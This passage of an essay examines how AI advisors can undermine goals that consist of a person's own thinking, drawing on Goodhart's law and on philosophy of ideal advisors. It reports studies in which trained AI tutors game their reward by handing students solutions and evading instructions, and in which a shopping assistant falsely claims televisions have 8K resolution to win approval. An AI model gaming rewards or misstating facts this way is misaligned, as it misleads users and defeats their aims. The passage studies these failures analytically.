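However, protecting an ability can mean making a subgoal harder for a while. A commenter under the post pointed out that restaurants sometimes close for renovation, which stops every chef from cooking but still serves the restaurant. A tutor who withholds an answer does something similar, which a strict rule against making subgoals harder would forbid.

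Another commenter thought that constraints are usually "either brittle or crippling". The alternative is to check each action against the final goal, but the same commenter pointed out that this requires having one. The accountant's advisor could run that check only if it knew why she was doing the puzzle. A defender of the proposal answered that hard constraints were only an illustration of the underlying idea. The useful part of that idea for an advisor is to assume by default that a request serves some purpose, even when the advisor doesn't know what it is.

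### When the stated goal is all the person wants

The default can be wrong. Nguyen points out that someone who plays poker for money wants the same thing inside the game and outside it. She wants to win because winning pays, so if the rules allow advice, a tip that wins the hand with less thought is a good tip. Similarly, someone who asks whether it is raining probably wants to know whether to take an umbrella, and a lesson in reading clouds would only delay them.

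Looking for the purpose behind a goal is meant to keep an advisor from undermining it, but can also lead the advisor to do so. If Schmidtz's runner wants exercise, the stationary bicycle is a fair suggestion. But he may want to run two miles "just for the sake of being out there running". An advisor that assumes he wants exercise and suggests the bicycle has then replaced his goal with one it made up.

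Even a correct history of someone's goals can mislead an advisor. Schmidtz describes Kate, who as a teenager wanted to settle on some career. She chose surgery and came to pursue it for its own sake. Schmidtz uses the example to show that a person can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another. An advisor that traced Kate's career back to its origin could truthfully tell her that law would have met her teenage goal just as well, but that wouldn't help her if she had asked how to close a wound.

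## How a substitute can satisfy the stated goal

Even an advisor that correctly guesses the purpose behind a request needs a way to tell whether its help served that purpose. It can't directly observe whether the accountant's mind is getting sharper, but it can see whether the grid is full, whether she takes the answer and comes back the next day, and whether she says she understood. These signs are reasonable proxies because they usually accompany what she wants. The argument that an advisor can undermine her goal depends on the claim that a capable advisor will often produce these signs without her doing the thinking.

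### The finished product

A correct grid is normally good evidence of reasoning because someone guessing fifty digits will almost certainly get some wrong. Teachers rely on the same principle when they mark homework they didn't see being done, since a wrong method usually gives a wrong answer.

But the link breaks once an advisor fills in the cells, because a full grid doesn't produce any reasoning. This is a case of *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) opens with the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

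David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the ways this can happen into four kinds, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. The sudoku illustrates *causal Goodhart*, in which the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so an AI system that learns to aim for length will write longer answers that are no better.

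El-Mhamdi and Hoang also distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, where increasing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a *strong* one, where it harms the goal. Writing a student's proofs more elegantly for her doesn't help her learn, and it harms her learning if it replaces practice. They prove that which law applies depends on how the gaps between measure and goal are distributed, and that harm is more likely when very large gaps are rare but not extremely rare.

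Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, produced this effect in an AI tutor. They trained a small language model by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat whatever gets a high reward. The tutor talked through maths problems with a student simulated by another language model. In one version, the reward was how often the student could solve the problem after the conversation. This training increased the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution from 29.3% to 89.5%. By this measure the tutor had become much better, since a conversation now raised the student's success rate by 36.2 percentage points instead of 11.3.

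The student took the test on the same problem, with the conversation still in front of it, so it could copy the solution. When the researchers added a large penalty for conversations that failed a check on teaching quality, the tutor gave away only 5.4% of solutions and the student's gain fell to 21.2 points. Less copying may explain some of that drop. Tutors with a low penalty also got round the rules, such as by leaving the student nothing to do but add 2 and 3, even when instructed not to. Greater ability didn't stop tutors from giving away solutions either. Among the untrained models from the same family, the largest did so about twice as often as the two smallest.

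An obvious improvement is to test the student on a different problem. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) gave the simulated student a new problem with the same structure and showed it only its own side of the conversation, so telling it the answer no longer raised the tutor's reward. A tutor trained on this test alone still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations because nothing in the training discouraged it, and the researchers had to add a separate rule against doing so.

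This result makes the premise about capable advisors easier to defend. An advisor can bypass a person's thinking out of a habit of answering, without gaining anything by it, and language models acquire that habit from training on questions followed by answers. The evidence of harm is less clear, because the simulated student gained just as much from the tutors that gave it the answers. But unlike a person, a language model with fixed abilities can't get out of practice.

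Their training also removed *fading*, in which a tutor gradually withdraws support, for example by setting work to do alone. The benefit of fading comes after the conversation ends, too late to affect the reward. According to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of work on AI tutors, frequent rewards are easy for a system to learn from but also easy to game, while later outcomes are closer to real learning but noisy.

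### What the person does

People usually stop consulting somebody whose help doesn't work, so acceptance, thanks and repeat visits are useful evidence that the help works. If a roofer's repairs leak, customers notice the water and find another roofer.

This evidence is weaker when the person wanted to do the thinking. The accountant gets her 7 at once and may well be grateful, whereas an advisor that asks her which digits are still missing from the row makes her wait and work. An advisor that learns from her thanks will learn to give her digits. Repeat visits can even be a sign of harm, because a student needs her tutor less once she has learned to write proofs and has to keep coming back if she has lost the ability.

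*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. An automated classifier flagged conversations with *disempowerment potential*, meaning they could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average.

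Approval was lower when users could see that something had gone wrong. It stayed above average in conversations where they had apparently adopted a false belief, which is consistent with their not knowing it was false. It was well below average where they had acted or judged against their own values, and many of those conversations contained signs of regret. Some users had sent messages that the assistant wrote for them and later said things like "it wasn't me". Somebody who wants to write their own love letter has a cognition-defined goal, and at least some of these users seem to have realised they had such a goal only after sending the messages.

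The study can't show what the same users would have thought of a different reply, and people who rate conversations may be unusual. It also doesn't count losing a skill as disempowerment unless the person needs the skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Training on human preferences doesn't necessarily reproduce the pattern in the ratings, either. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, a program that scores replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring replies didn't substantially change the share that were disempowering.

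### Approval now and benefit later

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested more directly what happens when training relies on approval from people who haven't yet seen the outcome. They trained two versions of one language model as a shopping assistant, using a larger model in place of customers to supply preference judgements about the conversations. For one version, the larger model judged immediately after the conversation. For the other, it first received a simulation of what the customer had bought and whether the purchase was suitable.

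The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of the two versions of the assistant. Participants had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about features the shop's list didn't show. They decided whether to buy and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the item.

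| Average result | Trained on immediate approval | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

*True utility* was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on its price. Customers of the assistant trained on immediate approval would therefore have been better off, on average, buying nothing. Yet their first ratings were very slightly higher than those of the other group.

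In an example from another model trained in the same way, the shopping assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. This is close to *adversarial Goodhart*, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* defines as a system actively manipulating the proxy. That 2022 paper describes its own models as too weak to do this. The shopping assistant needn't have planned anything, though, because training would reinforce a false claim that pleased the simulated customer.

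Buying a television is an end-state goal, and the customers learned the truth within minutes. A student may have to wait months for an exam and may never find out how well she would have done without help. She would need to see how she copes with the next proof alone, because seeing that today's homework is correct wouldn't help her much.

### The feeling of having understood

A person's own sense of having understood is closer to the real goal, and people often have little else to go on. This sense is fairly accurate when they work things out for themselves, because they keep noticing what they don't yet understand. A student who tries to prove that the square root of 2 can't be written as a fraction p/q, and can't see why q has to be even, knows which step she doesn't understand.

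A clear explanation can give her the same feeling without the attempt. Each line follows from the one before, and nothing shows her that she couldn't have found the next line herself. If the advisor keeps whichever explanations she feels she understood best, it will tend to select for that feeling. Students often misjudge how much they have learned, so feeling and learning can differ. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), which studies systems that adapt their answers to users' preferences, notes that the style a student prefers may not be the one that best supports learning.

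Part of this problem is *regressional Goodhart*, which arises whenever a proxy is an imperfect guide. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest person available probably isn't the best player. Similarly, the explanation that feels clearest probably feels that way partly because it is smoothly worded. An advisor can correct for this by discounting the highest ratings slightly.

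*Extremal Goodhart* is harder to anticipate. It occurs when optimisation moves outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. The student's sense of understanding developed while she learned from textbooks and human teachers, whose explanations leave gaps she has to fill. If an advisor removes every gap, she may feel she understands perfectly, and her experience with ordinary explanations gives her no reason to doubt it.

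She also can't easily correct the advisor. She can see that she didn't solve a sudoku it filled in for her, but when she wrongly believes she understands a proof, she will sincerely tell the advisor that its explanation worked. Asking her why the proof fails for the square root of 4 could expose the mistake, though neither of them has an obvious reason to ask.

### Giving a little credit to the means

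Giving these proxies even a little weight can misalign the advisor, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. This can happen when the advisor cares mainly about the student's mastery but adds a small credit for correct exercises, even though they are a step towards mastery.

They distinguish the *reward* of a state, which is how good it is in itself, from its *value*, which also includes what is likely to follow if one acts well from then on. A visit to the dentist has low reward and, usually, high value. A proxy *conflates* the two if it mixes value into reward. Formally, a proxy r̂ does so if

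c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V

where r is the true reward, V is the value, and c > 0 and k only change the scale and the zero point. The number β, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the *degree of conflation*. A small β means that the proxy is still mostly true reward.

Their example has three states:

- The *common state* has reward 0. An agent that chooses "move" leaves it with a small probability ε at each step and otherwise remains there.
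- The *instrumental state* comes next and has reward −1. "Move" leads on to the terminal state, and "stay" keeps the agent where it is.
- The *terminal state* has a large reward M. The agent then returns to the common state.

Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two. It therefore earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps on average, or about 0.19 a step. No agent can do better, and the result matches the general formula ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) in Marklund and colleagues' extended version (2025).

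Now suppose that the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental state 1 instead of −1.

| What the agent does | Average by the proxy | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Goes to the instrumental state and stays | 1 | −1 |
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the proxy will go to the instrumental state and stay there, which is the worst thing it can do. The proxy reward for that state is only a twentieth of the reward for the terminal state, but the agent can collect the smaller reward at every step, while it can collect the larger one only once in about 102 steps.

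The proxy is close to the truth, with a degree of conflation of only about 0.10. Any credit above about 0.2 for the instrumental state, which corresponds to a degree of about 0.06, would have had the same effect. More generally, the first theorem shows that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation β, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε guarantee that the agent with the best proxy score earns −1 a step. The proof in the extended version requires M above 9/β², which is 900 when β is 0.10, but the example shows that the failure can occur at a much smaller M.

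The example is so sensitive because the agent can't often reach the high-reward state but can repeatedly visit a state with high value and poor reward. Mastering a science seems to fit, because a student masters a topic once but can do exercises on it every day. The accountant's sudoku fits less well, since she can solve a new one every morning.

### Learning goals from people's choices

AI systems often learn what to aim for from people's choices, and people choose with the future in mind. This makes it hard for a designer to give credit only to ends and not to means. In an example by Marklund and colleagues, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, but we can't tell from her choice whether she likes them or just wants to be healthy.

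In the standard method, people compare two short pieces of behaviour, and the system infers rewards that would explain their preferences. Suppose both pieces start in state s, and one ends in state a and the other in state b. The method assumes that people compare r(s) + r(a) with r(s) + r(b). Marklund and colleagues assume that people also consider what can follow from the final state, so they compare r(s) + V(a) with r(s) + V(b). The shared r(s) cancels, leaving the difference in value between a and b. The method has no term for the future, so it records this difference in value as a difference in reward.

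Their second theorem states that if data from comparisons of this kind is unlimited and the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. This is complete conflation, with β equal to 1. In the three-state example, the learned reward is about 18.6 higher for the instrumental state than for the common state, although the true reward is 1 lower. A third theorem shows that an agent trained on these rewards again stays in the instrumental state, provided M is above roughly 1.01 when ε is 1/100. This covers nearly every case where the trip to the terminal state is worthwhile, since that requires M to be above 1. When people compare longer pieces of behaviour, the method learns a mixture of reward and value, and Marklund and colleagues expect the failure to persist.

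An AI tutor could learn the wrong goal in a similar way. Suppose parents compare short extracts from tutoring sessions, one ending with a correct exercise and the other with the student still puzzled. They may prefer the first because a student who completes an exercise correctly has usually learned something. A tutor trained on these choices could treat correct exercises as the goal itself. It would then have a reason to produce as many as possible, and the quickest way would often be to complete them for the student.

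This is an analogy, because the first theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also caution that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. However, they cite an agent in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* that had to use a ladder on its way to a key. Trained on a learned reward, the agent stayed on the top rung. Their hypothetical AI therapist is closer to tutoring. It gets credit whenever a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder resists a compulsion for a short time. A cured patient would leave, so the therapist keeps setting short exercises and never moves on to the longer ones that would cure the patient.

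The tutor also differs from the agent in the model because an exercise it wrote for the student may not bring her any closer to mastery. The agent in the instrumental state is always one move from the terminal state, so it has a real means to the goal but doesn't use it. Conflation explains why a system might pursue correct exercises, but the causal kind of Goodhart's law is still needed to explain why getting them doesn't help the student.

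Designers can sometimes give credit for intermediate steps without changing which behaviour is best, as Marklund and colleagues note, citing Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). In the three-state example, a designer could give the agent a reward of 1 for entering the instrumental state and subtract it when the agent leaves. Staying would then earn nothing extra, and moving on would again be best. To do the same for a tutor, the designer would have to know when the student had really made progress, and correct exercises were supposed to be the evidence of that.

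## What an advisor that understood the goal would say

Most of these failures happen because the advisor pursues something other than what the person wants. An advisor that understood why the accountant does her sudoku would know that a copied grid is worth nothing to her, so it wouldn't tell her the 7. So perhaps nobody with a good enough advisor needs to worry about cognition-defined goals. An advisor that is always right would understand the goal and do no harm, so one that hands over the answer must have misunderstood it.

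This objection succeeds against the argument so far, which assumed that the advisor receives only a stated goal. But it doesn't settle what an advisor that understood the goal could usefully say, or whether advice that is right each time she asks for it is also right over the years.

### Advice that leaves the solving to her

An advisor that understood the accountant's goal could still say a lot to her. Before she starts, it could pick out a puzzle she could probably solve with some effort. It could use a different grid to teach her a technique, such as this one: if all the possible places for a 4 in a box are in the same row, no cell in that row outside the box can hold a 4. It could tell her that she has been looking at one corner for twenty minutes and will see more after lunch. If she is stuck, it could say "look at the middle box again" or, giving away more, "where in that box can a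 7 go?"

How much harm each of these does depends on the goal. The accountant never cared who picked the puzzle, so loses nothing if the advisor picks it. But if an advisor always chose a would-be scientist's problems, she would be left unable to choose her own, even if it withheld the solutions.

The advisor could also say nothing, but silence can give away answers. Suppose the accountant knows that it would warn her of any mistake. If she writes in a 7 and hears nothing, she knows that the 7 is right, and she could fill the whole grid by trying digits until the advisor stays quiet. To leave the reasoning to her, it must sometimes stay quiet when she is wrong, and she must know that it does. Encouragement has a similar problem. A chess player who hears that there is a winning move in her position has already had help, because nobody would tell her that during a real game.

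### How much help is best

An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose the accountant would solve a particular puzzle unaided with probability p, and the advisor supplies a share h of the reasoning. (Here h stands for help, not for a history as it did earlier.) Help closes that share of the gap between p and certainty, so she finishes with probability p + (1 − p)h. Let the value to her be this chance multiplied by her own share of the reasoning:

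value = (p + (1 − p)h)(1 − h)

For a hard puzzle with p = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Share the advisor supplies | Chance of finishing | Her own share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.125 | 0.3 | 0.875 | 0.2625 |
| 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.3125 |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.3 | 0.228 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The best share h is 0.375 when p is 0.2. Multiplying out the formula gives p + (1 − 2p)h − (1 − p)h², which is largest at h = (1 − 2p)/(2(1 − p)), or 0.6/1.6 here. If p is 0.5 or more, that h is zero or negative, so it is best to give no help. An advisor that scores only completion sets h to 1. The grid is then certain to be full, but the value to her falls to 0, below the 0.2 she would have had alone.

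The advisor that understands her goal helps her here, as the objection predicts. But it has to understand the goal in some detail, because two people who would both say they like to work things out for themselves can want different amounts of help. One might count a puzzle as solved only if she had no hints, so the best h is always 0. The other might value a grid completed entirely by the advisor's reasoning half as much as one she solved herself. Her value is then (p + (1 − p)h)(1 − h/2), and the best h for the same puzzle rises to 0.875.

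### Right each day and wrong over two days

Now suppose she does a puzzle on each of two days and gets better through the reasoning she does herself. If the advisor supplies a share h of the reasoning on the first day, let her chance of solving the second puzzle alone be 0.2 + 0.4(1 − h). Her chance rises to 0.6 if she does all the reasoning on the first day and stays at 0.2 if she does none.

One advisor gives the best help for each day's puzzle as it comes. A far-sighted advisor chooses the help that gives the highest total. The last row of the table shows what happens if she has no advisor.

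| Advisor | Help on day one | Value on day one | Her chance alone on day two | Help on day two | Value on day two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-by-day | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.45 | 0.091 | 0.455 | 0.767 |
| Far-sighted | 0.125 | 0.2625 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.8125 |
| None | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The far-sighted advisor does best because it gives up some value on the first day so that she gets more practice. The day-by-day advisor leaves her worse off than no advisor, even though it fulfils the earring's promise of advice that is always better than the wearer's own idea. On the first day she gets 0.3125 with its help, when she would have got 0.2 alone. On the second she gets 0.455, when she would have got 0.45 without help that day. This advisor takes into account what she wants from each puzzle, but not how today's help affects how well she can reason tomorrow.

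A defender of perfect advisors can fairly reply that the far-sighted advisor is the perfect one, and that it is better than having no advisor. But that advisor has to do much more than know her goal. It also has to know how much she learns from struggling with a puzzle, and give weight to puzzles she hasn't started yet.

The result depends most on the assumption that she learns only from her own reasoning. If she learned just as much from reasoning the advisor supplied, her chance on the second day would be 0.6 in any case, and the day-by-day advisor would also be best over both days. The result also depends on how much practice helps. If practice adds at most 0.3 to her chance instead of 0.4, the day-by-day advisor is better than no advisor, by 0.721 to 0.700. The two are equal when practice adds about 0.34.

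The example also counts both days equally, although somebody who cares only about today's puzzle should take the bigger hint. And it leaves out discouragement. A beginner who fails four puzzles out of five may give up sudoku and get no more practice. An advisor that helped her finish more of them might keep her going.

### Help that one can count on

Help can harm a person even when she doesn't use it, because she knows it is there. In the essay *Free to Optimize*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes living by one's own strength as steering one's own future while understanding some of the connection between one's actions and their results. He thinks a much stronger helper can spoil this in two ways. It can remove the connection between the good outcome and the person's choices. It can also be so reliable, or seem so, that she no longer feels any pressure to use her own strength. He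 compares such a helper to parents who leave their children a hundred million dollars. The children still have plenty they could do but little they need to do, and some of them never become strong.

The sudoku formula can show what happens when the accountant loses the pressure to try. Suppose she tries hard when she knows that nobody will rescue her, and solves half her puzzles. When she knows the advisor will step in, she gives up sooner, and her chance of solving a puzzle alone drops to 0.2. The best the advisor can then do is supply 0.375 of the reasoning, which is worth 0.3125 to her, less than the 0.5 she would have had without the advisor.

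Yudkowsky rejects an advisor that pretends no help will come and then helps anyway, because people can want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. He is also wary of altering people so that they don't relax when they expect help, and prefers to look first for ways to change their surroundings. For the accountant, an honest advisor could commit to being unavailable until the evening.

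The lost connection between choices and outcomes is harder to see. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI system's goal is for you to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will make $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250. If you had done nothing, it would have given you the whole million, so your work made no difference to whether you became a millionaire, even though by one way of counting you earned 99.975% of the money. A second AI gives you a million dollars outright and leaves you to earn your $999,750 on top. Yudkowsky argues that the second AI has interfered less, despite giving you four thousand times as much, because every dollar you earn makes you a dollar richer.

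An imaginary critic in the essay objects that this makes what you want depend on how the helper reached its decision, even when it does the same thing. Yudkowsky accepts that. He wouldn't care who cured cancer or how, but he does care whether he became rich through his own efforts. A commenter offered a simpler account, that what matters is what the helper would have done if you had worked more or less hard. This seems better, because you can answer that question from the helper's policy without studying how it thinks. Another commenter correctly objected that your choice still matters under the first AI, since it decides whether you spend your life working or idle. But somebody who works to get rich wants the work to affect the money.

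The best help in the sudoku formula has the same fault as the $250. For every p below 0.5, it brings the accountant's chance of finishing to exactly one half. People who can solve one puzzle in five alone and people who can solve two in five will both finish half their puzzles. As the accountant improves, the advisor helps less and her results stay the same, so she would have to count the hints to find out that she was getting better.

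Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful helper could give people better rules to live under and then leave them alone. Gravity doesn't change to suit anyone's needs, so people learn how it works and use it instead of praying for exceptions. He got the idea from courts, which follow precedent partly so that people can predict the law and make plans. One reader worried that improved rules might be too complicated for people to use, and Yudkowsky answered that the helper could keep them understandable. Another said that knowing somebody had made life easier would take away all motivation to work.

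For the accountant, the equivalent is a good book of puzzles, sorted by difficulty, with the techniques explained at the front. The book doesn't give her more help when she tries less. But if she keeps getting stuck because of one misunderstanding, a tutor could notice and clear it up in a minute, which a book can't do.

### Advice from a better-informed self

An advisor that means to serve the accountant's real goal needs some idea of what is good for her. One approach in philosophy is to ask what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and made no mistakes in reasoning. Henry Sidgwick defined a person's future good as what he would now want if he could foresee and fully imagine the results of every course open to him. Peter Railton later defined a person's good instead as what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want. Rosati (1995) named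 theories of this kind *Ideal Advisor* accounts.

The sudoku shows why Railton's change was needed. A fully informed version of the accountant would already know where every digit goes, so she would have no reason to solve the puzzle. If the accountant's good were whatever that version wanted for herself, solving a puzzle could never be good for the accountant.

This mistake is a case of the *conditional fallacy*, which Shope (1978) named in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* and found in the work of several philosophers. People commit it when they define something by what would be true if some condition held, but overlook that the condition would change the thing they are defining. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, gives the example of somebody who has a reason to go to the library because there is something she doesn't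 know. If she were fully informed, she would not have that reason. David Sobel calls a reason *fragile* if it disappears once the person is fully informed. His example is a food that people are glad to have tasted once and never want to taste again. Somebody who has tasted it has no reason to eat it again but would recommend it to others.

The fallacy can arise without full information. Robertson imagines Emma, whose brain prevents her from thinking anything through soundly. A pill would cure her, but it causes endless pain to anyone who can already think soundly. Emma seems to have a reason to take the pill, but a version of her who could work that out would have a strong reason not to.

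Railton and Michael Smith avoid the library problem by asking what the informed self would advise the actual person to do, rather than what it would do itself. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, explains the difference with an example that Smith adapted from Gary Watson. After a humiliating defeat, a squash player is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational player would shake hands. If the actual player tried that, she would hit her opponent, so her rational self would advise her to leave the court and calm down. Similarly, the informed accountant can know that the answer is 7 and advise her actual self to look at the middle box again.

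This supports the objection that a perfect advisor does no harm. Another part of Tubert's account also supports it, by separating desires that depend on other desires from those that don't. The advisor takes the independent ones as given and corrects the dependent ones when they rest on a mistake. Somebody may want to drink from a glass because he wants a gin and tonic and doesn't know that the glass contains petrol. A good advisor ignores his wish for that glass. Similarly, if the accountant wants to hear the digit only because she wants to solve the puzzle, her wish rests on a mistake, since hearing the digit won't solve it.

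Tubert also holds that advice must take the person's present abilities as given, because there is no point in advising people to do what they can't. This seems right for the squash player, who will have calmed down by the evening, but it causes trouble when the abilities depend on earlier advice. After ten years of relying on an advisor, a person may no longer be able to act on "work it out yourself", so on this view the advisor should give her more help instead. That advice would suit the person she has become, but we can't judge whether the advice that brought her to this point was good just by knowing what she has reason to do now.

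### When being informed changes what one wants

Asking for advice doesn't remove every form of the conditional fallacy. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes an example from a philosophy class in which a man's strongest desire is that his mind should never decline. He would rather die than become stupider than he had been. Railton's informed self has unlimited mental powers and may well share this desire. When it imagines being in the man's actual condition, it sees a terrible decline and wants him to die, even though he hasn't declined at all.

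The post discusses two repairs. One is to interpret the desire as about the man's actual abilities, so that his informed self wants only to be no stupider than the actual man. The other is to have the informed self suppose that it is, and always has been, the actual man. Either would help with the accountant. An advisor that could solve any sudoku instantly might find it painful to imagine her morning of solving them with a pencil, but it should judge that morning by what it is like for someone with her abilities.

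Railton apparently thinks that full information can change what a person ultimately wants. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* treats this as puzzling and gives the example of people who learn all the facts about snails and then want to count blades of grass. It argues that this would reveal a quirk of human psychology and wouldn't give anyone a reason to count grass. The matter isn't settled. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, says that his own earlier answer to whether reasoning can criticise people's basic desires was wrong. Railton's account continues to attract criticism, including from Zhuang in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*.

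This dispute matters to the accountant because an advisor that is allowed to correct her ultimate wants could decide that she would be better off not caring who solves her puzzles. It would then replace her goal based on what a hypothetical, better-informed version of her would want.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a similar proposal for superintelligent AI. Roughly, the AI would do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves perfectly. People like that would have no use for a sudoku, so it matters whether they are choosing for themselves or for the people who exist now.

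### When hearing the advice changes the facts

So far the informed self has only wanted things for the accountant, but an actual advisor also has to tell her something. "You are about to see that the 7 can only go in the top left cell" may be true until the advisor says it, because once she hears it she can no longer discover for herself where the 7 goes.

In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) builds this difficulty into the theory. In the version he finds most defensible, the informed self must assume that the person will learn what it wants for her. It may want her to have a desire only if she could rationally adopt that desire once she learned this. She doesn't have to follow the justification herself, but someone she reasonably trusts must be able to, at least in principle. Shemmer says advice that fails this test is an imposition rather than advice.

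The requirement has a drawback, which Shemmer illustrates with a man who wants to see the latest Bond film. His informed self knows that he will hate it and wish he had seen a drama. But it is a good action film, which is what he wants, so nothing anyone could tell him beforehand would give him a reason to change his mind. On this version of the theory, the drama isn't part of his good, although most people would say he would have been better off seeing it. Shemmer concludes that we have to give up either the theory or that intuition.

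Some cognition-defined goals are like the drama. A student who has never really understood a proof doesn't know what understanding one is like. Her advisor might correctly predict that she would come to love it, but if she only wants to pass the course, the advisor can't persuade her by appealing to what she already wants. A teacher in this position usually asks the student for a few weeks of trust.

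### What "take me off" means

"Better for you if you take me off" avoids these problems. Hearing it doesn't spoil anything, she can act on it, and it leaves all the thinking to her. If the two-day example is a fair guide, it is also the right advice for somebody whose goal includes her own thinking and who would otherwise follow everything the earring said. In that example, she gets 0.8 with no advisor and 0.767 with the day-by-day one. The anonymous reader suggested that the warning was about an earring that serves only subgoals. The example shows that an earring that understood the real goal could also have reason to give it, if it later chose its advice one decision at a time.

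But an earring that can foresee this harm could presumably avoid it by helping less. The far-sighted advisor gets her 0.8125, more than she gets alone. Alexander's earring doesn't limit its help, and it ends up controlling individual muscles. "Take me off" makes most sense as the best advice from an advisor that won't limit its help later.

The advice also depends on what the wearer will do. In a comment on Scott Alexander's post, gjm11 proposed wearing the earring for only a day or two each week, and taking it off for a month if it ever recommended something he could see no plausible reason for. He wondered whether it would still begin by telling him to remove it. With the numbers in the example, it might not, since a little help can be better than none, but the earring would have to predict whether he would keep to his rule.

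The example gives a reason why the earring might not repeat the warning. Once the accountant has had the day-by-day advisor's help on the first day, she is slightly better off keeping it for the second (0.455 against 0.45), partly because the example ends there and leaves her nothing to practise for. If a long-term wearer can no longer manage by herself, taking the earring off might also be bad for her, in which case an earring that is always right couldn't tell her to do it. This doesn't explain why the earring also doesn't repeat the warning to someone who has worn it for an hour, for whom the advice is presumably still good. Alexander's rules allow the earring to leave out right advice as long as the advice it does give isn't wrong.

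The wearer's choice to ignore the warning doesn't settle the matter, because she had very little to go on. The earring gave no reason and didn't mention what would happen to her brain. It hadn't yet advised her on anything else, so unless she knew its history, she had no evidence that it was worth listening to. A year of perfect advice would give her that evidence, and it would then be strange to trust everything the earring had said except the first thing. The reader pktechgirl couldn't see how anyone could accept all of its commands but that one. The chronicle records nobody who disobeyed the earring without regret, which implies that every wearer came to regret ignoring the warning.

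The wearer also decides again every morning whether to keep the earring on, and what she stands to lose changes as she gets out of practice. Few people would think a doctor had done enough if she mentioned before the first dose that a painkiller was addictive, then renewed the prescription for twenty years without mentioning it again.

The earring never repeats its advice to take it off, even to wearers who would change their minds if they heard it again. Its silence suits a wearer with an end-state goal, who understands the risk, cares only about how her life turns out, and would rightly find a daily warning tiresome. Kadmi Rachumion took the earring off after two hours of asking it questions, while he was still making his own decisions. But a wearer who has come to ask the earring about everything would also ask it whether to take it off, and it would not advise her to do so again.

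## Whether the advisor's thinking can count as one's own

The argument so far assumes that the advisor and the person are separate thinkers. A wearer who follows the earring in everything may no longer be separate from it. If its thinking has become hers, the earring has not bypassed her thinking, and she solves any sudoku that it solves.

The fullest defence of this reply is the 2026 essay *contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring*, which answers a post by a blogger called Dentosal. Dentosal had spent a couple of months using Claude as a diary that wrote back, and was finally doing things they had put off for years. They had loose rules about what to hand over. They felt it would be very wrong to have Claude write the post and mildly bad to ask it for topics, but fine to ask for feedback on a job offer as long as they kept control of the decision. Interpreting art bothered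 them most, because Claude's interpretations were usually better than their own. Dentosal wondered whether Claude was like training wheels or whether their agency was like a muscle that needs use, and guessed that it was a bit of both.

### The case for the earring

The essayist thinks Dentosal may be right about Claude, but that the story doesn't show what most readers take from it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

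1. What matters about a person is how their mind works, including their memories, goals and character, and not what it is made of.
2. The earring preserves the wearer's goals and character.
3. The wearer's neocortex has wasted away, so the earring must now be doing the work that it used to do.
4. The wearers endorse the result.
5. People already delegate much of what they do to parts of the brain they don't consciously control, and some rely on medication, without losing themselves.
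6. So the wearer's mind has moved into the earring and has not been destroyed.

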